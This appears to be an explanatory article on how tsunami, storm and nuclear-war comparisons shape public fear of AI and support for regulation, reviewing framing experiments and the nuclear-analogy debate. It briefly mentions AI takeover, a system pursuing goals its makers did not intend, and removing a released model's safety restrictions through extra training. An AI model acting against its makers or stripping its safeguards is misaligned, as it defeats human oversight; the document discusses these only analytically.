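# Effects of disaster and nuclear metaphors on public fear of AI

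## Metaphors, comparisons and how their effects are measured

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to another danger, such as a storm, a flood, nuclear weapons or Skynet, the military computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Psychologists and communication researchers want to know whether such comparisons change what people fear and which laws they support. Many of the careful experiments on this question concern other subjects, chiefly crime, illness and climate change, so much of what can be said about AI is inferred from them.

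In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July the director James Cameron, whose 1984 film *The Terminator* introduced Skynet, told Canada's CTV News that he had warned people in 1984 and they hadn't listened. In May 2024 Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said that AI was hitting the labour market "like a tsunami". The fears discussed here are mostly larger than job losses: an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, and extinction risk, the chance that AI causes the death of all humans.

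A metaphor speaks of one thing as if it were another. Its source is the thing it borrows from, and its target is the thing it describes. A metaphor's implications are the conclusions a listener carries over from source to target. A framing effect is a change in people's opinion of an issue caused by how someone describes it. A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade by making people afraid. Some messages are both fear appeals and metaphors, but "AI may kill everyone" is a fear appeal with no metaphor, and "AI is the new electricity" is a metaphor that frightens almost nobody.

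### "AI is a tidal wave"

In this sentence the wave is the source and AI is the target. Most listeners already know a few things about tidal waves, and the sentence invites them to apply that knowledge to AI:

- Size. A tidal wave is bigger than anything in its path.
- Speed. It arrives before people are ready.
- No author. Nobody made it or decided to send it.
- No off switch. Once it is moving, people can run or build walls, but they can't call it back.

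Metaphors also hide things, a point that Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, takes from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. The wave metaphor hides the companies that build AI systems, the choices their staff make about what to train and when to release it, and the laws that could constrain both. Its suggestion that AI is big and fast is at least arguable, but most people who use the metaphor would not defend its implication that nobody makes AI and nobody can turn it off.

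The wave metaphor may make people feel helpless, or in the terms of this research, lower their perceived efficacy, the belief that a proposed response, such as a law, would work. Water images can also suggest particular responses. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* gives the example of the European phrase "refugee flood", which makes fences look like the natural answer because people stem floods with dams. A wave of AI might likewise suggest barriers, evacuation or giving up. The wording alone is not enough to determine which of these implications readers take away.

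Natural-force metaphors for AI are common enough to be worth testing. *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent studies on the blog Making Science Public, lists natural forces among the metaphors that recur in research on media coverage of AI. The survey found no academic metaphor analysis devoted to the language of AI safety.

### Metaphor and literal comparison

In a literal comparison, the speaker claims that two things are alike in a stated respect, as in "An AI disaster could kill as many people as a nuclear war." This may be false, and it can't be tested by experiment, but it is a claim about the world. Someone who says "A storm is coming" commits to very little until they explain what the storm stands for. Matthijs Maas similarly argues in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI review of AI metaphors in policy, that in some sense a metaphor can't be wrong, only more tenuous or less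 suitable for a given purpose.

Arguments about nuclear comparisons often confuse one kind of similarity with another. When an advocate says that the death toll could be similar, a critic may reply that software is not a bomb, contains no uranium and is used for homework. These differences are real, but they don't address the claim about the death toll. Advocates make a similar mistake if they argue only that the stakes are comparable and then propose an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They would also need to argue that governments could detect and control AI in much the same way as nuclear technology. References to Skynet are harder to classify. Some speakers mean only that AI is sinister, while others are making a prediction that can be disputed, in which a military hands its weapons to a machine and the machine turns on its operators.

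Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI collects 55 analogies for AI. Its summary table includes weapons of mass destruction and nuclear weapons, but not storms, floods or waves. Maas argues that analogies shape technology policy at every stage, from which inventions attract money to how judges read statutes. The evidence for this is mostly historical. Early debates about nanotechnology, for instance, drew on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms. Frightening images have had mixed results. Campaigners who stressed the gruesome injuries from blinding lasers and landmines helped to get those weapons banned, but the same approach has done less for the campaign against "killer robots". Cases like these show that images and policies are associated, but not that the images caused the policies, since the events that made an image popular may also have influenced the policy.

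### Isolating the image

An experiment can better isolate the effect of a metaphor or comparison by using two groups that differ only in what they read. A computer assigns each participant to a group at random, so that anxious, cheerful and well-informed people end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. One group reads a text containing the metaphor or comparison, and the other reads a control text that is identical except that plain words replace it. Everyone then answers the same questions, often on a rating scale such as 0 (not at all worried) to 10 (extremely worried).

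The gap between the two averages means little until one knows how much people's answers vary anyway. A common measure of effect size, Cohen's *d*, divides the gap by that variation:

*d* = (average with the image − average without it) / standard deviation

If the readers of the wave text average 6.0, the control readers average 5.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5, then *d* is 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. Some studies report a correlation, *r*, instead. For small effects and groups of equal size, *d* is about twice *r*.

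Studies most easily go wrong in their choice of control text. For example, one group might read "AI is a tidal wave, and leading scientists fear it could end humanity", while the other reads "AI is a new technology that many firms are adopting". If the first group is more afraid afterwards, the cause could be the metaphor, the mention of scientists or the mention of extinction. Statistical analysis can't separate these effects, because every reader who saw one of these elements saw all three. Researchers can separate the effect of the metaphor from that of the warning by comparing four texts (wave and warning, wave alone, warning alone, neither).

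### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

The best-known experiments of this kind changed very little between texts. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The report called crime a beast for half the readers and a virus for the other half, with identical crime figures. The researchers had already asked 28 other people what a city should do about a literal beast or a literal virus. People wanted to hunt and cage the beast, and to find the source of the virus and stop its spread. The researchers therefore predicted that "beast" would push readers towards enforcement, meaning police and prisons, and "virus" towards social reform, meaning schools and jobs.

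| Experiment | Where readers met the word | Chose enforcement, "beast" | Chose enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening sentence, with matching verbs there and later | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | Once, in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | Only in a synonym exercise before the report | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | Once, in the first sentence (readers chose what to investigate) | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | Once, in the last sentence (same task as 4) | 31% | 36% |

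The third and fifth rows are the most informative. Thinking about a beast beforehand had no effect, and neither did reading the beast metaphor after the facts. When the metaphor works, it seems to do so by changing how people interpret what they read next. Most readers didn't notice its influence. In the first experiment, only 3% identified the metaphor as an influence, and most cited the statistics. The metaphor also didn't change the majority view in the first two experiments, where most readers favoured enforcement whichever word they read.

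In a follow-up, 939 people chose the best policy from a list. Enforcement was the choice of 42% of those who read the "beast" metaphor, compared with 31% of those who read the "virus" metaphor. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, readers who had forgotten the metaphor minutes later were as likely to choose a policy that matched it as readers who remembered it. The metaphors had no consistent effect on Republicans, who already leaned towards enforcement.

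Comparing "beast" with "virus" does not show what either word does compared with plain language. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, therefore added a third version, "Crime is a problem". They ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, and found no effect of metaphor in any of them. The first three had about 250 participants each and could easily have missed a small effect; the researchers calculated that they needed at least 967. The fourth had 1,026. On a scale where 0 meant two reform policies and 2 meant two enforcement policies, participants in the fourth experiment averaged 1.10 after reading "problem", 1.05 after "beast" and 1.09 after "virus".

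Two of the four experiments also asked for people's views before they read anything, and those views did change after reading. In the American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15 whichever word people saw, so reading about crime in Addison was enough to raise it. Similarly, an article about machines wiping out humanity may frighten readers through its subject, and researchers running a before-and-after study with no control text would attribute that fear to the tidal wave metaphor in the headline.

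In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), the original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, argued that one option on the list, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed its meaning. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), raters placed it at 59 in 2011 but at 37 in 2014. When watch programmes were counted as reform, the combined data from the large Steen experiment and their new one showed the predicted effect, with 34.0% for enforcement under one metaphor and 29.6% under the other. Under the old coding, the difference ran opposite to the prediction.

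A recoding that turns a null result into a positive one deserves some suspicion, even when the reason for it is plausible. The better evidence in the reply is a second new experiment, which dropped the disputed option and asked 521 participants to choose between street patrols and school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read the "beast" metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the "virus" one. This gap of under 8 points, compared with 18 in the first study, was only just statistically significant (*p* = .039). The gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment was 22 points. Most likely, the metaphor effect exists but is smaller than the first study reported, and modest changes in the questions can make it disappear.

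The reply also raised two objections to how Steen and colleagues measured the effects of metaphor, and both matter for AI. The first is that asking people the same question before and after a text may itself alter the second answer, because some will stick to what they said and others will guess that they are supposed to change. The second is that "problem" makes crime sound less severe than "beast" does, so it is not a neutral control. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 248 people how severe each phrase made crime seem, on a scale up to 100, "beast" averaged 80, "virus" 78 and "problem" 58. "Horrific problem" scored 81, so it is a closer match, though a much more ordinary phrase. A study that compares "AI is a tidal wave" with "AI is a technology" has the same flaw. Its control should sound about as grave as the metaphor, as "AI is an enormous and fast-moving danger" does. Otherwise, the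 study will measure the effect of graver wording along with the effect of the metaphor.

### War, race or issue

Climate change resembles AI risk more than crime does because it is global, gradual and hard to picture. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) compared two metaphors with plain wording. According to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*, 3,000 Americans each read a short invented news article online. One version described the United States as waging a war against climate change, another described it as running a race against climate change, and the third called climate change an issue. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and said they were more willing to change their behaviour to conserve energy and resources. It made no difference whether the article's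 targets were in the near or distant future.

Readers of the plain version mostly fell between readers of the war and race versions, so comparing war with race overstates the effect of using either metaphor instead of ordinary language. The smaller difference between the war and plain versions is better evidence of whether war metaphors raise alarm. The study's measure of willingness also relies on what people reported in a survey.

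Alarm and willingness to act can rise in different people. Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025) found in *The climate battle in America* that war metaphors alarmed Republicans, while Democrats were more likely to act. A study of AI that measures only fear, or only support for a law, would miss such a split.

### How large the effects are overall

Results vary between experiments, so meta-analyses, which pool many of them, give steadier estimates. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, review three that cover metaphor. One from 2002 found an average advantage of metaphor over literal language of *r* = .07, and another, covering studies from 2001 to 2015, found .09. The third looked only at political topics and found *d* = 0.11, with a larger effect on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10). A *d* of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen person who read the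 metaphor would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who read the plain text about 53 times in 100. These averages are too small to support Stone's claim, made in writing about AI policy, that well-chosen metaphors are highly persuasive. Other kinds of framing have larger effects. For example, describing the same gamble in terms of gains or of losses shifts choices by a *d* of around 0.5.

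According to the review, metaphors work better when the source is familiar and clearly structured, and when that structure fits the target. Position also matters. In the 2002 analysis, the effect reached *r* = .42 when a message about a familiar subject used a single fresh metaphor near the start. Metaphors also have more effect when the answer options repeat them. In one experiment, people read about deadlock in Congress described as either theatre or war, then chose between two remedies. The remedy that matched the metaphor had a 13.4-point advantage when the remedies continued the imagery ("close the curtain", "bring a truce") and a 7.8-point advantage when they used plain words. If a pollster describes AI as a wave and then asks whether government should "hold it back", some of the result will come from the phrase "hold it back".

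It is hard to say whether these conditions make metaphors more or less effective for AI. A tidal wave is a familiar source with an obvious structure, and Flusberg and colleagues expect metaphors to guide people most on abstract subjects for which they have no ready-made picture, as seems to be the case with AI takeover. But the large .42 figure came from familiar targets, and AI takeover is not a familiar target, though many people do have a ready-made picture of it from Skynet.

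Strong metaphors can also have unintended effects. The review describes an experiment in which people who read about a cancer patient's "battle" agreed more with fatalistic statements about the disease than those who read about a "journey". In another experiment, violent and dehumanising metaphors in an anti-immigration message made readers more favourable to immigration.

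## AI as a storm, wave or tide

Officials, company leaders and authors have described AI as a wave in recent years. The best-known uses are about subjects other than human extinction, often jobs. Georgieva, the IMF head who spoke of a tsunami in 2024, used the word again at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. *Wake up, AI is for real* (Bove, 2026) reports that she expected it to hit young people and entry-level jobs. She also said of AI that "we don't know how to make it safe", according to Business Today's *AI ‘tsunami’ will leave young workers & middle class at risk* (2026), but she used the tsunami metaphor to describe AI's effect on the labour market.

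In February 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, used the metaphor more broadly, to describe general upheaval from models close to human-level intelligence. "It's as if this tsunami is coming at us," he told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath, and he compared people who doubt it to onlookers who call the wave a trick of the light. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had helped to make the wave. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had already called his 2023 book on AI and synthetic biology *The Coming Wave*. It is also about general upheaval, but it comes closer to the subject of mass death than the other examples because it discusses engineered pandemics.

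Wave metaphors can express enthusiasm as well as fear. In *Hunting for AI metaphors*, Nerlich (2024) found that some writers feared an AI tsunami crashing into the labour market, while others wanted to ride it. *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* records that by late 2025 people were also using "flood" and "deluge" for AI slop, the mass of poor-quality text and pictures that AI produces. Counting how often people call AI a wave would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many fear an AI takeover.

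### Urgency or resignation

Comparing AI to a natural disaster, which nobody causes, could affect readers in two opposite ways. People take tsunami warnings seriously, so the comparison may make AI seem more dangerous and a response more urgent. But people can only prepare for a tsunami, not prevent it, so a reader who thinks of AI the same way might favour retraining workers and protecting power grids against attack. The same reader might see less point in licensing the training of large models or banning superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks), because those measures assume that people are building AI and could stop.

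*Reasoning COVID-19*, a study of the spatial metaphors people used during the pandemic, argues for the second effect. Calling something natural implies that it lies outside human society and follows only its own laws, so talk of a "perfect storm" or a "tsunami" may turn attention away from the responsibility of particular people and institutions. The study based this argument on the meaning of the words and didn't test it on readers.

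Speakers who use the image do not always draw the conclusions it suggests. At Davos, Georgieva's remedy was to "invest in skills and prepare communities", as quoted in IANS's *A tsunami is hitting labour market with AI*. This advice fits the tsunami metaphor, but an economist would probably recommend the same for job losses however they were described. Amodei was disappointed that governments had done so little about the risks, according to NDTV's *An AI Tsunami Is Coming, And No One’s Ready*, so he was using the wave to call for action. Suleyman argues at length in his book for containing the technology.

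Audiences may be less careful. An experiment to test this would need to ask about prevention and preparation separately. Asking only about fear wouldn't be enough, because a frightened reader might want to stop AI or might only want to get out of its way. No published experiment seems to do this, or even to test a storm, wave, tsunami or tide image for AI. The nearest evidence comes from studies of immigration and of real storms and floods.

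### A flood and a wall

Jimenez, Arndt and Landau (2021), in *Walls Block Waves*, asked whether talk of immigrants "flooding" into the United States makes people favour a wall on the Mexican border. They first analysed 4,067 tweets and found that water metaphors were rare, appearing in 1.91% of tweets with the hashtag #BuildTheWall, 0.60% of those with #DeportThemAll and none of those with #NoWall. This is consistent with the metaphor increasing support for a wall, but people who already wanted a wall may simply have been more likely to use it.

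The researchers then ran the same experiment twice in early 2019, when the wall dominated American politics, with 737 participants in all. Everyone read an opinion piece that partly blamed undocumented immigrants for a weak economy. In one version immigrants "come into our nation". In the other they "flood into our nation", and the piece includes a few more water phrases. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they supported the wall, how well it would deter illegal immigration and how safe it would make them feel.

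A simple comparison of the two groups showed no effect (*p* = .57). After the researchers adjusted for how conservative people were and how much they supported Donald Trump, those who had read the flood version averaged 3.22 and the others 3.01 (*p* = .01). The adjustment is defensible because, in the second experiment, chance had put stronger Trump supporters in the plain-language group, which would hide an effect of the metaphor. But the researchers had not predicted needing it. They tried it in the first experiment, where the result was still not significant (*p* = .08), and repeated it in the second, where the result was significant (*p* = .04). The standard deviation was about 2 points, so the gap of 0.21 gives a *d* of roughly 0.1, which is about the average for political metaphors.

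The flood wording may have worked without making immigration look worse. In a pilot study, 302 people read one of the two versions and then said how big a problem illegal immigration was, how they felt about illegal immigrants, and how many they thought crossed the border each day. The two groups' answers didn't differ detectably, although the sample was too small to rule out a slight difference. If the result holds for AI, a wave metaphor could change which policies people like without making them more afraid.

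It also complicates the worry about resignation. The water metaphor slightly raised support for a border wall, a restriction that fits the image because walls hold back floods. A limit on AI that advocates describe as a dam or a sea wall might gain support in the same way, though this is a guess. The border wall was already famous, an advantage few AI laws have, and Jimenez and colleagues could not say whether the metaphor would have worked otherwise.

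### Storms that attack

The immigration study used water as a metaphor for immigration. *Mother Nature’s Fury* (Hauser and Fleming, 2021) instead described real wind and water disasters as attackers. Its three studies, with 1,936 participants in total, therefore show the effect of attributing something like agency to a disaster that no one caused.

In the first study, 363 Americans imagined living in a North Carolina beach town as a hurricane approached. A third read a plain report, a third read one that described the storm as a vehicle, and a third read one that described it as an enemy.

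| Wording of the report | Deaths predicted (median) | Homes destroyed (median) | Would evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ("make landfall") | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| Vehicle ("veering towards") | 10 | 150 | 88% |
| Attacker ("poised to strike") | 21 | 200 | 96% |

The two later studies used a flood in Kingston, Ontario, and compared only the attacker and vehicle versions. The effects on expected damage were smaller, with a *d* of 0.15 among 636 people and 0.20 among 937. Across all three studies, the attacker wording reduced the share of people who intended to stay put, or not to prepare to leave, by 5 percentage points.

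The last study also varied the weather forecast. Readers told that the flood would be minor rated the likely damage at 3.06 out of 5, and readers told that it would be major rated it at 4.33. The metaphor raised the average only from 3.73 to 3.92, less than a sixth of the forecast's effect. The metaphor's effect did not fade when readers had a forecast, which suggests that people do not rely on metaphors only when they lack facts. Still, a credible estimate of the danger may do more than a vivid verb to make the public take AI risk seriously.

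In the hurricane study, the wording did not change how worried, fearful or anxious people expected to be, probably because most had already chosen 6 or 7 on a 7-point scale. It also did not change whom they blamed when they imagined losing their home.

The same storm seemed deadlier when it was described as an attacker, so the most frightening image of AI is probably not a disaster without intent. Many wave metaphors slightly suggest an attacker anyway, such as Georgieva's tsunami "hitting" the labour market. The flood studies hint that people who think a disaster is unstoppable are not too resigned to act, at least to save themselves. Every reader learned that the water could not be stopped or contained, but 86% to 91% in the first study would still have packed an evacuation bag and emergency kit. Hauser and Fleming had no reason to ask about prevention, which is the response that matters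 for AI law.

Economic crises resemble AI more than hurricanes do, because people cause them. *The landslide's conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect* compared literal Mandarin descriptions of an economic crisis with descriptions of it as a landslide, and found that the metaphor influenced readers' judgments. The researchers advised officials and journalists to match the metaphor to the severity of a crisis to avoid causing panic.

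### Who gets the blame

Ordinary grammar can leave out the makers of AI as thoroughly as a wave metaphor can. "AI is replacing clerks" mentions no employer, and "the chatbot gave dangerous advice" mentions no company. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) tested how such sentences affect blame. Researchers at the University of South Carolina gave students a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other version opened with the company that created the chatbot, and said the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

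The researchers recruited 157 students and analysed the answers of the 122 who finished and remembered the story correctly. They reported that presenting the AI as the one that acted reduced the blame on the company. It also increased the blame on the AI, but only among students with little experience of AI. One would expect this pattern if describing AI as an independent force leads people to blame its makers less.

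The averages make the finding look fragile. The company's average blame score was 72 when the AI was described as the doer and 69 when it was described as a tool, a slight difference in the opposite direction to the reported effect. The AI's scores were 50 and 49. The reported effects appear only in a statistical model that accounts for each student's experience with AI. The researchers had a reason to prefer the model, because many students chose 0, 50 or 100, and averages describe such answers badly. Still, with 122 students and *p*-values of .036 for the company and .032 for the AI, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Both groups blamed the company most. Both versions ended with the families preparing to sue it, which may have led students to see it as the culprit regardless of the wording.

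Unlike the Dr. A.I. story, a tsunami metaphor includes no company. It might therefore shift more blame away from companies, but the study can't show how much more.

### Echoes and amplifiers

Some communication researchers have tried to put people back into descriptions of AI. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners on how to talk about the technology. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate social issues, based the advice on research with 8,255 people across the United States. Of these, 7,867 adults took part in three online survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, and the rest took part in interviews, focus groups or a pilot survey. Much of the data is from before or just after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

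The institute was interested in bias and social harm, such as police software that sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods because past arrest records are skewed. It tried out metaphors including steroids, a telescope, a rigged game and a paper shredder, and recommended saying that AI "echoes" the biases in its training data and "amplifies" them by spreading them faster and further. Both metaphors trace the harm back to society, whereas the wave metaphor makes it seem to have no source.

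In the survey experiments, people who read a short message answered the same questions as people who read nothing:

- Echo. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75% higher than in the group that read nothing. When the message added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, it was 6.5% higher.
- Amplifier. Agreement that AI is unbiased fell by 4%, and agreement that biased AI causes harm rose by 3.6%, which the institute counts as only a marginal effect.
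- Human role. One message explained that people choose the data, design and monitor the system, and interpret its results. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans fell by 4.4%, or by 6.2% when the message also mentioned human bias.

The echo had little effect until the message made a literal claim about power. Because the comparison group read nothing, all these figures measure the effect of a whole paragraph about AI, and the metaphor was a small part of that paragraph. The surveys also asked about support for new rules and confidence that government could reduce bias, but the graphs in the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement cover neither.

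The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit that followed in August, advises campaigners not to lead with stories of AI as an unstoppable force and not to present its harms as inevitable. This is close to a warning against tidal-wave metaphors. The advice may be good, but none of the messages in the experiments described AI as unstoppable or its harms as inevitable, so the data do not show whether such stories make people give up.

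The limited support comes from the interviews and focus groups. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. When they read that AI finds patterns in data but isn't conscious as humans are, they seemed reassured and began to talk about AI as something people control. The institute counts this as a success, because it wanted to move the conversation from existential threats to present harms. But its surveys did not measure belief in extinction risk, and most people who warn of a takeover would concede that AI isn't conscious as humans are. They worry that a system might pursue goals its makers did not intend, which would not require consciousness.

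## Comparing AI with nuclear weapons and nuclear war

People build nuclear weapons, unlike tsunamis, and governments have spent eighty years trying to limit them. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can therefore frighten an audience while keeping it clear that people make AI, which a wave metaphor obscures. Advocates can also cite the history of nuclear treaties, inspectors and safety agencies as evidence that governments can control a dangerous technology. The best-known use of the comparison is a one-sentence statement that hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed in May 2023.

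### The 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some had expertise in nuclear weapons, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies the effects of nuclear war on the atmosphere. The Center said it wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. The statement is one sentence long, which suits that aim because people who disagree about the details can all sign it.

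Read literally, the CAIS statement is about priority. It gives no probability of extinction, no date and no account of how extinction would happen, and it does not claim that AI resembles a bomb or a virus. But "alongside" is vague. The research organisation Rethink Priorities suggested in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* that some readers would take the word to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war. Others would take it to mean that AI is in roughly the same class, or only that it belongs on a list of risks worth working on.

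Headlines gave the comparison with nuclear war its strongest meaning. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the technology site Engadget titled its story *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. Anyone who read only the headlines would have seen a claim about the size of the risk, which went further than the statement the signatories had signed.

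The words "nuclear war" may also bring to mind a sudden blast, a weapon whose effects everyone knows and an enemy state that fires it. None of these fits an AI takeover very well, since a takeover could be gradual, nobody has seen one, and it might begin in the data centre of a company in the reader's own country. The enemy state is probably the most misleading, because a reader who pictures one may conclude that it is safest to build powerful AI before the enemy does. In the press release, however, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war and should put the same effort into AI.

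### Feature by feature

Advocates usually base the comparison on the scale of the possible harm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many use nuclear weapons as the closest precedent for a technology that could cause a global catastrophe. But the evidence for the two dangers is very different. People know what an atomic bomb does to a city because the United States dropped two of them in 1945. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) pointed out that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. The claim about AI is therefore a forecast. It could still be correct, as were physicists' warnings about atomic weapons between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945.

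Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves peaceful and harmful ends. Governments can at least distinguish between peaceful and harmful uses of nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero describe American nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, in which the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself. AI has no equivalent of enriching uranium to bomb grade, a step that peaceful users don't need and inspectors can look for. The same AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could, working in the same way, help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

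A nuclear weapon also has only one use, while a general-purpose AI system can write software, translate letters and tutor children. A ban on building such systems would therefore deprive the public of much more than a ban on building nuclear weapons does. For lawmakers, this may be the most important difference, because voters would notice the loss.

Journalists often write about an AI arms race between the United States and China. According to Hatz, scholars tend to reject that term for AI as a whole because the two countries are competing over a general technology, not a single weapon. They do accept that military AI could produce a real arms race. The pressure to cut corners may be similar in either case. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of an arms race and a patent race. In this model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and investing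 in safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner.

AI most resembles nuclear weapons in its dependence on scarce materials. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can produce. Training an advanced AI model requires large numbers of specialised chips, and Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the necessary computing power. Only a few companies can make the best chips, so governments could intervene at that stage.

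However, the chips are harder to find than uranium. Reactors and centrifuges are bulky, few states have them, and intelligence agencies watch those states closely. Chips are not radioactive, and many ordinary businesses own some. But Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is with nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early.

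Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models can spread by copying. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them at almost no cost and remove the model's safety restrictions with a little extra training. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) accepts the nuclear comparison for the consequences of AI, which could be global and irreversible, but thinks arms-control treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads this easily.

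AI models are easy to copy. If anything, this supports the 2023 signatories, since a danger that spreads freely is harder to contain. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to control the models the way governments control plutonium.

### How useful is an imperfect comparison?

In the strongest defence of the comparison, Hatz argues that researchers can learn from nuclear history without assuming that AI is much like a bomb. Some researchers borrow concepts from that history. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower knew that it would not survive the other's retaliation. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rival powers refrain from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's data centres.

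Other researchers look to nuclear history for mistakes to avoid. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have had countries hand dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They also conclude that countries behind in AI would be just as suspicious of a plan that froze the current ranking. Hatz also reviews work by Ord, who points out that Soviet spies stole secrets from the American bomb project despite its tight security. Ord infers that an AI company can't count on keeping a long lead over its rivals, so it should not put off safety research until just before it builds something dangerous.

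Failed plans can also make new ones seem less outlandish. Between 1944 and 1951, officials seriously considered giving an international body control over nuclear technology, then the most powerful in the world. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived that idea for AI, and could point out that proposals on this scale once reached Churchill and Roosevelt.

This defence is partly convincing, but Hatz chose works that engage with nuclear history in order to make recommendations about AI. Nearly all the people who wrote them must have thought the comparison worthwhile before they started, so the review can't show how often it misleads people. The comparison's benefits also depend on knowing the history. A historian may think of the Baruch Plan, but most people who read the headlines of May 2023 would have pictured a mushroom cloud.

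Klyman and Piliero make the strongest case against comparing AI with nuclear weapons. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons succeeded because a few governments held the technology and had to move heavy equipment to share it, whereas private companies dominate AI. They count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. They therefore expect an attempt to tightly restrict AI to fail and to distract governments from rules that might work.

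Klyman and Piliero prefer rules that limit what countries do with a technology but still allow them to have it. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union kept their warships but restricted dangerous manoeuvres near each other. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents promised not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither country could stop the other from learning how to carry out such attacks. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations, and they would require companies to assess the risks of advanced systems in secure facilities before release.

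The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Klyman and Piliero agree that restrictions on chips can limit who builds the most advanced models, but they think it is nearly impossible to stop a model from spreading or being misused once it is built. That is a strong objection if the danger comes from criminals and terrorists, who can do harm with a copied model that is a year old. It is weaker if the danger is an AI takeover, which would most likely involve the most capable systems at the time, and those take the most chips to train. A promise between two presidents would do little to restrain a system that was acting against its makers' wishes. But Klyman and Piliero also observe that AI is becoming much cheaper, so a limit on chips that stops a dangerous project this year may not stop it a few years later.

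### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

In February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that nuclear winter is a better comparison for AI than nuclear explosions are. In a nuclear winter, soot from cities burned in a nuclear war could block sunlight for years. Harvests would fail, and people could starve even in countries that no bomb had hit. Responding to the 2023 statement, they argued that comparing AI with a nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking, which made the Cold War arms race more dangerous. They see AI as a disruption that spreads unpredictably through connected systems, and they think it has already begun with AI-written disinformation, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and fake images and video.

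An AI catastrophe could build up gradually, with no single event equivalent to a missile launch. Fake news might weaken trust in elections, automated trading might make markets more fragile, and public services might come to depend on software that nobody fully understands. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived could bring down several of these systems together.

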